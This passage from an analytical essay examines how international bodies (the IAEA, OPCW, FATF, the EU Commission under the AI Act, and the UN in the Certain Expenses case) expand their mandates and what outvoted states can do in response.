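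The agency went ahead. According to the NTI, a US non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, it finished updating the 53 existing plans in 2016 and has since written plans for other states. VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), a study from a Vienna research centre, found that the concept was still debated. The contrast with the Protocol suggests that governments may object more to a modest change they were not asked about than to an intrusive one they can decline. But poor communication and worsening relations between Russia and the West probably added to the dispute, so the lack of consent does not explain all of it.

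### Iran and the Protocol

Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003, a year after an opposition group revealed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran never ratified the Protocol but applied it provisionally until February 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. It resumed provisional application in January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, which lifted sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021, which Associated Press (2025) describes as a response to the American withdrawal. Iran's consent thus depended on what it stood to gain. Ratification would have made that consent harder to withdraw, because a protocol in force normally lasts as long as the safeguards agreement.

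While Iran applied the Protocol, inspectors used it in 2019 and 2020 to visit undeclared locations, where they found traces of uranium that Iran did not adequately explain. Traces of this kind led the Board to find on 12 June 2025 that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This helps explain why a government might prefer not to apply the Protocol.

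After February 2021, Iran sent no updated declarations under the Protocol and allowed no visits under it, while inspections of declared facilities continued. The four years before the first Israeli strikes in June 2025 show the drawback of optional consent most clearly. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at Natanz but could not follow up a suspicion about a workshop elsewhere. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the director-general told the Board that the agency could give no credible assurance about undeclared material until Iran applied the Protocol again.

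Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 on the same day, but the agency treats that decision differently because it regards the code as a legal obligation that Iran cannot suspend on its own. In November 2025 the Board declared that Iran "must comply fully" with its safeguards agreement, including the code, but only called upon it to apply the Protocol (IAEA 2025). The Board's resolution of June 2026 again insisted on the code and did not mention the Protocol. Western governments can also invoke Security Council resolutions, reinstated in September 2025, that call for Iran to apply and ratify the Protocol. Even so, the Board's wording shows that it still distinguishes the obligations Iran has accepted from those others want it to accept.

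The difference has mattered less since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. After further attacks began in February 2026, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes a report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency stated that it could not conclude even that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use. That material included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the strikes. *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (JNS, 2026) reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran argues that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb the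 sites again.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a joint statement by Russia, China and Iran that the decision "lacks a legal basis". It judges the Council unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure.

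A compulsory Protocol would therefore not have guaranteed access, since Iran now also withholds what its binding agreement requires. It might have helped between 2021 and 2025, when Iran still admitted inspectors to declared sites, because keeping them out of other sites would have broken a clear obligation. But the agency could not have made the Protocol compulsory in 1997 unless each state agreed to change its existing safeguards agreement, and the governments that declined the Protocol could have declined that change too.

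## The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the power to attribute attacks

In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to let its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The IAEA had offered its members a new protocol that each could decline, but the OPCW's members decided by majority on behalf of all 193. Russia voted against the decision and still calls it unlawful.

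### Investigations before 2018

The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, check that states have declared and destroyed their stocks. They answer to an Executive Council of 41 governments and to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote.

The staff also investigate alleged attacks. Before the 2018 vote they could report whether someone had used chemical weapons, "but not by whom", as UN News (2018) put it. This limit was less clear in the treaty itself. The International Peace Institute (2017) explained that inspectors acting under Article X examine whether anyone has used chemical weapons, while those acting under Article IX can in certain cases examine whether a particular state did. An annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations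 in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, also requires inspectors to report anything that might help identify a weapon's origin, such as an impurity in a sample.

The Fact-Finding Mission, the OPCW team that examined alleged attacks in Syria, was explicitly not allowed to attribute them to anyone. *Strengthening Global Regimes* (Anthony, 2020) describes how this limit applied after an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. The team had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the attack had happened and, if so, identify the chemical.

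In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate body, the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Council ordered all parties in Syria to give it access. The Mechanism worked for two years. Its investigators found Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the use of sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They attributed two other attacks to Islamic State.

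The Council had set up the mechanism for one year and renewed it once. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed further renewal in October and November 2017, and the mandate lapsed with several important cases still uninvestigated. Because the mandate expired unless the Council renewed it, any one of the five permanent members could close the investigation with a veto.

### The decision of June 2018

Governments that wanted the investigations to continue turned to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. The poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 gave them a further reason to act. In May, eleven of these governments, including Britain, France and the United States, asked for a special session of the Conference. The request needed the support of a third of the members, and according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025),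 65 states backed it. Some members wanted to wait for the regular meetings in November, which would have left more time to seek a consensus.

Britain drafted the text, and thirty other states supported it. The main provisions of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) were:

- The Secretariat would "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It could take up a case only if the Fact-Finding Mission had found that use was at least likely and the joint mechanism had not already reported on it.
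- The Secretariat would report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and pass information to a UN body that was collecting evidence for criminal trials.
- Any state investigating a possible attack on its own territory could ask the director-general for experts to help identify those responsible.
- The Conference affirmed that someone should identify the perpetrators of every chemical attack on a member's territory, and stressed the "added value" of an independent investigation by the Secretariat.

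The decision has no end date, so its opponents cannot end it by blocking its renewal, as Russia did with the joint mechanism. They would have to win a vote to repeal it.

The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) confirms that the Conference adopted the decision on 27 June by 82 votes to 24. Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela had each proposed an amendment, and none won more than 23 votes. China, India and South Africa were among the states that voted with Russia against the decision.

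SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, counted 26 abstentions. The Conference decides matters of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting, which excludes abstainers. The decision won 77 percent of the votes cast, but it would have failed if 18 of the abstainers had voted no. Russia's complaint that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision was accurate, but the treaty does not require a majority of all members.

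### The legal argument

The disagreement begins with the powers of the Conference. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference may take decisions on any matter related to the treaty, including the functions of the Secretariat. It also reviews compliance and acts to promote the treaty's purpose. Supporters relied on these clauses in the decision's preamble. Using chemical weapons breaks the treaty's central promise, so it is hard to see how the members could review compliance without ever asking whether a particular state had used them.

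Russia replied that general powers are not enough. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), its head of delegation argued that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame and that the Conference could act only within the powers the treaty gave it. The fullest academic defence of that position is Orakhelashvili's *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020). He relies on the 1996 WHO opinion to argue that a procedurally correct vote cannot validate an ultra vires act. But he concedes that attribution isn't inherently outside the OPCW's competence, and that the Conference could arguably set up its own attribution body.

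His main objection is that the Conference gave the job to the Secretariat. Article VIII describes the Secretariat's role as assisting the other organs and carrying out verification, and he takes verification to cover whether states possess chemical weapons, not whether they have used them. The Indian Embassy in the Netherlands' *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018) raised a similar concern, warning that the decision gave the director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and made the investigator a judge as well.

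The supporters' best answer is paragraph 37 of the same article, which also gives the Secretariat any functions "delegated to it by the Conference". Orakhelashvili reads this narrowly, arguing that the Conference cannot delegate tasks to the Secretariat that the treaty did not foresee. His distinction between possession and use is less convincing, because the annex on alleged attacks gives inspectors detailed powers to investigate use.

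Paragraph 40 also requires the Secretariat to tell the Executive Council about doubts over compliance that it cannot resolve, and the annex requires inspectors to report clues to a weapon's origin. The 2018 decision borrowed this language, defining the new task as reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. This made attribution look like an extension of work that the treaty already required. However, the annex governs investigations under Articles IX and X, whereas the mission to Douma rested on an agreement with the Syrian government. Naming a culprit is also different from passing on a clue. Orakhelashvili objects that paragraph 40 sends doubts about compliance to the Council, while the decision sends them back to the Secretariat. The decision does, however, require regular reports to the Council.

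Russia and India argued that only an amendment could give the organisation the power to attribute attacks. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members with none voting against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Either Syria or Russia could therefore have blocked an amendment alone. Opponents could say that this was the protection they had accepted when they joined. Supporters could reply that the members had also agreed to a Conference that decides by a two-thirds majority, and that requiring an amendment would let any state accused of an attack veto the means of investigating it.

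Russia's last objection was that only the Security Council may attribute attacks. Kalamanov called attribution one of the most important parts of the Council's exclusive power to coerce states. This is the weakest of Russia's arguments. Even Orakhelashvili, who considers the decision unlawful, accepts that establishing responsibility is not enforcement and does not inherently belong to the Council alone. He does think the OPCW's investigations are less effective because, unlike the Council, it cannot order a state to open its territory.

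No court has ruled on whether the OPCW may attribute attacks, but on balance its supporters have a slightly better reading of the Convention. Chemical attacks are the OPCW's main concern, whereas the WHO had asked about a subject outside its field. The compliance argument works less well for armed groups, which are not parties to the treaty. Even some supporters accept that the role was new. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria’s Chemical Weapons Program* concedes that attribution "falls outside the original directive" of the Convention.

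### The budget votes

After losing in June, Russia and its allies tried again at the regular session in November 2018. They first proposed a decision to curb the new powers, but members rejected it by 82 votes to 30, according to The Moscow Times (2018). They then challenged the OPCW's budget, which members usually adopt by consensus. The Conference had never before been asked to vote on a budget.

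The challenge failed, and the Conference adopted a 2019 budget that included money for identifying perpetrators in Syria. Opponents needed more than a third of the votes cast to block it, but they had won only 27 percent in the vote on curbing the powers. They were also opposing the whole programme over one small item, so states that had doubts about attribution but valued ordinary inspections had good reason not to join them.

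Donors could also have paid for some of the work anyway. Russia complained that the organization had added €4 million to its budget for attribution, and Orakhelashvili notes that a further €1.3 million for 2019 was to come from voluntary contributions. This safeguard is of little use to a minority that controls neither the budget nor the donors. Under Article VIII, a member that refused to pay would also lose its vote once its arrears reached two years' dues, unless the Conference made an exception.

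### What the investigators found

The director-general created the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. It first had to interpret its own mandate. The paragraph on Syria refers only to "perpetrators", whereas the paragraphs on other countries add organizers, sponsors and anyone "otherwise involved". Anthony reports that the team nevertheless read "perpetrators" to cover everyone directly or indirectly involved, reasoning that the Conference had wanted to continue the joint mechanism's work. The team also said that it was not a court and could not establish criminal guilt.

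In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times at Ltamenah in March 2017. In response, the Executive Council concluded in July that Syria had used chemical weapons and had failed to declare and destroy all its stocks. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the vote as 29 to 3 with nine abstentions, one more than the 28 votes required. The threshold is two-thirds of all Council members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

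A second report, on an attack at Saraqib, followed in April 2021. That month, the investigations led the Conference to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. The penalty was limited to Syria's rights within the organization. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, says the suspension was based on clauses that let the Conference take measures to ensure compliance.

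By January 2026 the team had issued five reports identifying the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* describes the latest, in which the team found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. Syria's new authorities, who took over after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, helped the investigators. Assad's government had refused to cooperate with them, and the OPCW could do little about it.

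### Attribution outside Syria

Supporters had hoped for more than an investigation in Syria. After the 2018 vote, a British envoy told reporters that the members had established the principle of "a general attribution arrangement", according to Arab News. The text of the decision supports that principle, but its orders to the Secretariat cover only Syria.

After the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, OPCW experts took samples at Germany's request. Laboratories working with the organization identified a nerve agent similar to the novichok group, the kind used in Salisbury. The OPCW did not name a culprit, but the French and German foreign ministers said they saw no plausible explanation other than Russian responsibility.

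The director-general settled the OPCW's position in November 2025, after several delegations had raised the subject. He told the Conference that universal attribution had been "out of the question" in 2018 and that the members would never have agreed to it. He said that the passage about added value states a principle, and that a team for any other country would need a new decision by the members. Without one, his staff can still help a state with its own investigation if the state asks.

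This is an unusual case of an official declining an expansion that he could have defended using some of the text. It fits poorly with the theory that staff widen their mandates whenever states leave them room. But he had good reason to be cautious, because claiming more would have put the team's existing work in Syria at risk. In TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025), Russia's representative agrees with him that the decision concerned only Syria but disputes its validity, maintaining that any attribution by the OPCW exceeds the Convention.

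### What an outvoted state can do

The members made this expansion in public, by a recorded vote and under a rule they had all accepted. This avoided most of the problems that governments had complained about in the IAEA's state-level concept, but it did not reassure the states that lost the vote. In late 2018 the Convention's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) attributes this partly to disagreement over attribution. In November 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that members now called for votes too readily and that this was eroding the Convention's authority. Supporters of the decision can fairly answer that waiting for consensus would have given Russia, Syria's closest ally, the same veto it had used in the UN Security Council.

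The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the losing side few legal remedies. A single state usually cannot take an international organization to court, and under Article XIV a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. The Conference or the Executive Council can ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes it. But if members treat the request as a matter of substance, it needs a two-thirds majority in either organ, far more support than Russia has had.

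An outvoted state can put its objection on record, as Russia has done repeatedly, and the right-to-strike opinion is a reason to do so. The state can also refuse to cooperate with investigators, although this may hurt it politically, or withdraw from the Convention and lose its vote.

The most practical protection for opponents is to build a blocking minority before the next proposal. A team for another country would need a new vote, and 42 opposing votes could defeat a coalition as large as the one that won in 2018. Russia and the 23 states that voted with it would therefore need to win over 18 more, most likely from the governments that abstained.

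## Two time-limited mandates: the Financial Action Task Force and the EU AI Act

A sunset clause ends a mandate unless its supporters find the votes to continue it. The OPCW's decision on Syria is open-ended, so its opponents have to find the votes to repeal it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's standards against money laundering, worked under a sunset clause for almost thirty years and then dropped it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses tacit renewal. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change some of the Act's technical rules. This power lasts five years and renews automatically unless the EU's legislature stops it.

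### A temporary body with no treaty

The G7 created the Task Force at its Paris summit in July 1989 and asked it to report by the following April. At first, the Task Force had 16 members and concentrated on money from drug trafficking and organized crime, according to a speech by its president (FATF, 2019).

The Task Force has no founding treaty. Instead, its members' ministers approve a mandate, which the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015) treats as non-binding. Until 2019 each mandate had an end date. LatestLaws, an Indian legal site, describes this as a "fixed life-span", under which the Task Force would have closed unless ministers specifically decided to continue it.

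### How the lists work

The Task Force calls its standards Recommendations, and no country has a legal duty to the Task Force to follow them. Even so, 205 jurisdictions had committed to the core standards and agreed to peer evaluation by 2019, according to IFC Review's *FATF* (2019). Only 36 countries and two regional organizations were members at the time.

Much of the pressure to comply comes from public lists. The Task Force published the first in June 2000, naming 15 jurisdictions as uncooperative, including Russia and Israel, which both later became members. It now keeps two. The "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. For those on the "black list", the Task Force asks all countries to apply extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. The Task Force reported that in the year to mid-2019 it placed five more jurisdictions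 under this process and released one.

The Task Force cannot fine a listed country, but foreign banks examine that country's payments more closely, or stop handling them, because their own regulators expect caution. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The UN Security Council added to the pressure in 2005 by strongly urging all states to implement the Recommendations.

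Members can come under pressure too. The Congressional Research Service (2012) noted a warning that the Task Force would suspend Turkey's membership in 2013 unless Turkey tightened its laws. Turkey passed a new law on terrorist financing in February 2013 and kept its membership. But most countries affected by the standards are not members, so they had no vote on whether to renew the mandate or what to put in it.

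### What each term added

| Term | New work during the term |
|---|---|
| 1989–1994 | Forty Recommendations, aimed mainly at drug money (1990) |
| 1994–1999 | Proceeds of other serious crimes (1996) |
| 1999–2004 | Public listing of countries (2000); terrorist financing (October 2001) |
| 2004–2012 | Cash couriers (October 2004); proliferation financing (February 2012) |
| 2012–2020, replaced in 2019 | Virtual assets such as Bitcoin (October 2018) |
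| Open-ended, from 2019 | Environmental crime; a new focus on fraud (2026) |

Some of these additions only applied the original task to more crimes. A smuggler of rare timber has to hide his profits much as a drug dealer does. Terrorist financing was a larger change. Laundering rules are concerned with where money came from, but terrorist funds are often legal to begin with, so the rules on them are concerned with where the money is going. The same is true of proliferation financing, which means paying for the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

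The Task Force began the two largest additions to its work between renewals of its mandate. It took on terrorist financing at an emergency meeting in Washington seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with almost three years of its term left. It adopted a standard on proliferation financing in February 2012. Ministers endorsed this work when they renewed the mandate two months later, describing proliferation financing as a new threat in FATF's *Ministers renew the mandate of the Financial Action Task Force until 2020*.

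The 2004 renewal followed a similar course. According to its published mandate, the Task Force had made "considerable progress" since 1989 but still had "a major task to perform". Ministers extended the mandate by more than eight years, compared with about five for each earlier term. They wanted stability and continuity, though BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) reports that they allowed for a mid-term review. In *FATF mandate renewed for further eight years*, the Task Force's executive secretary was already discussing cash couriers as a possible next subject. The standard on them followed that October.

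### Did the end date restrain the Task Force?

There is no sign that the time limit on the Financial Action Task Force's mandate restrained its expansion. Ministers never let the mandate lapse, and no renewal removed a major task. Staff might have proposed more tasks if the mandate had been permanent, but the record since 1989 gives little reason to think so.

The clause also applied to the Task Force as a whole. A government that disliked the work on terrorist financing could threaten only to let the entire body expire, including the work on drug money that it wanted. Few governments would make that threat, and fewer would carry it out. The joint OPCW–UN investigation in Syria did end when its term ran out, because Russia wanted it to end and could veto its renewal. The Task Force decides by consensus, so a determined member could have obstructed its renewal too, but none wanted it to end.

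The strongest argument for the clause is that it made ministers reconsider what kind of body they wanted. In the *Declaration of the Ministers and Representatives of the Financial Action Task Force* (2012), they chose to keep the FATF as a task force because that structure had "served it well", and they asked for transparent and predictable decision-making. That choice may have delayed the growth of a larger permanent organization. But ministers valued the structure for its flexibility, which also makes it easier to add subjects.

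In 2016 the Task Force began a review intended to strengthen its institutional basis, governance and legal status, according to its report to the G20 (FATF, 2019). On 12 April 2019, ministers made its mandate open-ended, twenty months before it was due to expire. FATF (2019) explained that the threats were "enduring concerns" that needed sustained political commitment. Ministers also agreed to meet every two years from 2022, and under the mandate the Task Force is to respond to "significant new and emerging threats" to the financial system, as Orrick's *FATF releases permanent mandate to combat money laundering and other proliferation financing* (2019) reports.

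The change was reasonable, because money laundering would continue after 2020 and a renewal that ministers always grant is mostly paperwork. But members gave up the only date on which the Task Force's work would have stopped unless they renewed its mandate, and at the same time they gave it a broad instruction to look for new threats. The ministerial meetings are a weaker check, because nothing expires if ministers fail to agree. Ministers used their April 2026 meeting to add a focus on fraud, according to Lokmat Times' *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through coordinated action* (2026).

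### What the Commission may change in the AI Act

The EU's legislature has two parts, the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Both had to approve the AI Act. In the Act, they allowed the Commission to amend certain parts by itself, through measures called delegated acts.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to delegate to the Commission only the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The legislature must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power in the law itself.

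The AI Act therefore gives the European Commission a closed list of powers. The current text, in the Commission's *Article 97*, identifies each by article number. Among other things, the Commission may update the technical documents that developers must keep, the procedures for checking high-risk systems, and the list of uses that count as high-risk.

The Commission may also change the compute threshold for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The Commission "shall" amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware.

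The Act names eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of those areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It could add a new kind of hiring tool, for example, but not farm management, because agriculture is not one of the eight areas. Banning a practice outright requires new legislation.

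### How the power continues and how it can end

The original powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on how it has used them at least nine months before that term ends. They then renew automatically for further five-year terms, without limit, unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before a term ends. The first deadline for objecting falls around the start of May 2029, a few weeks before the next European elections. An extension by default seems likely, because a parliament about to dissolve is not in a good position to reconsider a technical power.

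The Parliament or the Council can also revoke a power at any time, without the other's agreement. They can withdraw one power and leave the rest in place, which the Task Force's members could not do by letting its mandate expire. Revocation does not undo delegated acts already in force. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and then lost the power to change it, the new figure would still apply.

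The Parliament and the Council can each block any new act. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts an act, and then notify both institutions. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act can go ahead sooner if both say that they will not object.

Under Article 290, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, to object to a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against the motion. The Council needs a qualified majority, in this case at least 72 percent of the member states (20 of the 27) representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so no single government can block a delegated act.

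The Council has used this kind of check under another law, in a dispute that also involved the Task Force. In February 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated act listing 23 places as high-risk for money laundering. Twelve were already on the Task Force's lists, but the Commission had added others, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The Council unanimously rejected the list within a month, objecting that the process was not transparent and did not respect the listed countries' right to be heard. The United States and Saudi Arabia had also protested, so the case shows that the check works when powerful governments object. It is weaker evidence that the Council would block a technical change that few ministers notice.

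### The court's limit on delegation

If neither institution objects in time, the EU's Court of Justice can still annul the act. The leading case, *Parliament v Council* (case C-355/10, decided on 5 September 2012), arose under an older delegation procedure, but the same limit on essential elements applied.

In 2010 the Council adopted rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. It relied on a clause in the EU's border code that allowed "additional measures" on surveillance, rather than passing new legislation. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, detain the people on board, and take them to a country outside the EU. They also covered rescue at sea and where to land the people rescued. Members of the Parliament tried to veto the rules but fell short of the required absolute majority, and the Parliament then sued.

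The Court annulled the whole decision. It reasoned that giving guards these powers required political choices between conflicting interests, and that the powers could interfere with people's fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. It rejected the Council's argument that the provisions on rescue were non-binding guidelines, because the plans for each patrol had to include them. The Court left the rules in force until new ones could replace them, and the Parliament and the Council passed a replacement regulation in 2014.

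Two parts of the judgment would help a state that worries about a widening mandate. The Court held that judges must decide on objective grounds what is essential, so the body that uses a power cannot settle the question for itself, whereas the IMF's Executive Board largely can. The Parliament was also able to sue even though it had not vetoed the measure.

A change to the AI Act's threshold would probably survive such a challenge. The legislature itself chose the duties and the underlying test of high-impact capabilities. The threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. Replacing the threshold with a test based on a company's revenue would be much harder to defend.

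### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers yet. *AI Act*, a calendar by the law firm Arendt with updates to July 2026, lists two implementing regulations, which set out how to apply the Act without changing it, but no delegated acts. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

Governments and experts have pressed the Commission to use its power over the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, MLex reported in 2025, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the figure in a study for the Commission, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. An internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold as a priority, according to LexisNexis'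 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

This delay can widen the law's scope. Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Each one that does may bring its developer under the stricter rules, although nobody has voted to extend them. Most safeguards against mandate expansion require a body to get permission before it acts, so they do not stop a rule from widening through the body's inaction.

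The Commission's first annual review of the lists, in May 2026, also led to no delegated act. Many governments saw no need to change the high-risk list, since the rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply. The review identified a possible gap in the bans, concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), but the Commission could not close that gap itself.

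The legislature closed it in the Act's first substantive amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The process took about eight months from the Commission's proposal, which is fast for EU legislation. This speed weakens the argument that only delegated powers can keep up with AI, although legislators may have moved quickly because important deadlines were close.

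The amendment left the original list of delegated powers intact and added two more, each with its own five-year term from 27 July 2026. One concerns the procedure for approving the organizations that certify high-risk systems. The other lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements for certain products where other EU safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission must do this by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission thus gained power, but the legislature requires it to use that power to reduce the burden on companies without lowering overall protection.

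### Who has to act

On paper, the Task Force had the stricter time limit, because it would have closed at the end of a term unless its ministers agreed to renew it. The Commission's powers under the AI Act are extended automatically unless a majority in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects. Yet the stricter rule never ended the Task Force, because its members always wanted it to continue. The AI Act's rule is untested, since the first term has not yet ended.

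A good reason to prefer tacit renewal for technical rules is that a power to update a threshold should not lapse because legislators were busy with an election. The drawback is that the end date gives a minority of governments no bargaining power. Under a true sunset clause that required consensus for renewal, a minority could ask for limits in return for its vote.

The AI Act relies less on its end date than the Task Force did, because the Commission has a closed list of powers and the legislature can block a single act or withdraw a single power. These checks depend on institutions that most treaty bodies lack. The European Parliament is separate from the governments in the Council and has its own staff to examine what the Commission sends it. Any member state can also ask the Court of Justice to annul a delegated act, even if every other government supports it. A country on the Task Force's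 grey list has no comparable court. If a treaty body copied only the tacit renewal, its powers would continue by default, and an outvoted member might have no way to challenge them.

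## Refusing to pay: UN peacekeeping and later funding disputes

A government that has lost a vote and has no court to turn to can still refuse to pay. The Soviet Union and France did so in the early 1960s, when they considered UN peacekeeping operations unlawful. The International Court of Justice ruled against them in 1962, but they still refused to pay and kept their votes in the General Assembly. The United States, which had tried to make them pay, then reserved its own right to withhold money. It now owes the UN more than any other member.

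### The forces in Egypt and the Congo

The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. Its drafters expected members to promise troops to the Security Council in advance, through agreements under Article 43, but no state ever concluded one. When Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, British and French vetoes blocked the Council, so the General Assembly took over. By 7 November it had set up the United Nations Emergency Force to supervise a ceasefire. The soldiers entered Egypt with its government's consent and had no authority to drive foreign troops out. No member voted against the resolutions that created the force.

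The members found it harder to agree on who should pay. The secretary-general at first suggested that countries sending troops pay some of the costs and that the UN raise the rest outside its normal budget. In December 1956 the Assembly charged the first $10 million to all members in proportion to their ordinary dues, and it charged members again in later years.

The Congo operation had a firmer legal basis. The Security Council authorized it in July 1960, without a dissenting vote, after the newly independent country asked for military help. It was also much more expensive. The Assembly appropriated $100 million for the first ten months of 1961, more than the UN's regular budget for the whole year.

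The Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN forces in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. Their objection had some merit. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a military operation proposed there, but the veto protects it less if a majority in the General Assembly can launch the operation anyway and charge the objector for it. This argument applies better to the force in Egypt than to the one in the Congo, which both states had allowed the Council to authorize.

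### Certain Expenses

In December 1961 the Assembly asked the Court whether the costs of the two forces were "expenses of the Organization". Article 17 of the Charter requires members to bear such expenses as apportioned by the Assembly. France had proposed an amendment asking the Court to rule first on whether the Assembly had approved the spending in conformity with the Charter. The Assembly rejected the amendment, but the judges held that they could still consider the question.

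The Court answered yes in the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). The vote was nine to five, and the International Court of Justice lists its own president and the French and Soviet judges among the dissenters. The majority rejected each of the main arguments against payment:

- Some states argued that Article 17 covers only administrative costs. The Court found no such limit in the text, and noted that the UN budget had long included operational work, such as $6.4 million for technical programmes in 1962.
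- Opponents also argued that only the Security Council may act to keep the peace. The Court replied that the Council's responsibility is "primary", not exclusive. The Charter reserves enforcement against a state for the Council, but a force that enters with the host's consent is not enforcement.
- On another view, the Article 43 agreements were supposed to settle who pays. The Court held that the article did not apply to these forces, and that the Council could not be powerless just because nobody had concluded the agreements.
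- In the Congo, the secretary-general had chosen which countries would send troops, a choice that critics said belonged to the Council. The Court pointed out that the Council had considered his reports and repeatedly confirmed his authority.

The Court also gave a more general reason, which it thought might have been enough by itself. An expense counts as a UN expense only if it serves one of the UN's purposes, which are broad but not unlimited. When the UN takes action that it can justifiably call appropriate to one of those purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires the Organization".

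The Court reasoned that if the wrong organ takes an action that fits the UN's purposes, the irregularity is internal and does not necessarily release the UN from its debts. A company may likewise have to honour a contract that its manager had no authority to sign. The delegates who drafted the Charter had rejected proposals to give the Court the final word on the Charter's meaning. The Court therefore concluded that each organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction.

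This presumption makes practical sense because a firm that sells trucks to a UN force cannot be expected to study the Charter first, and the UN could hardly operate if every bill were open to challenge. But it requires the objecting state to show that an action falls outside purposes as broad as international peace and security.

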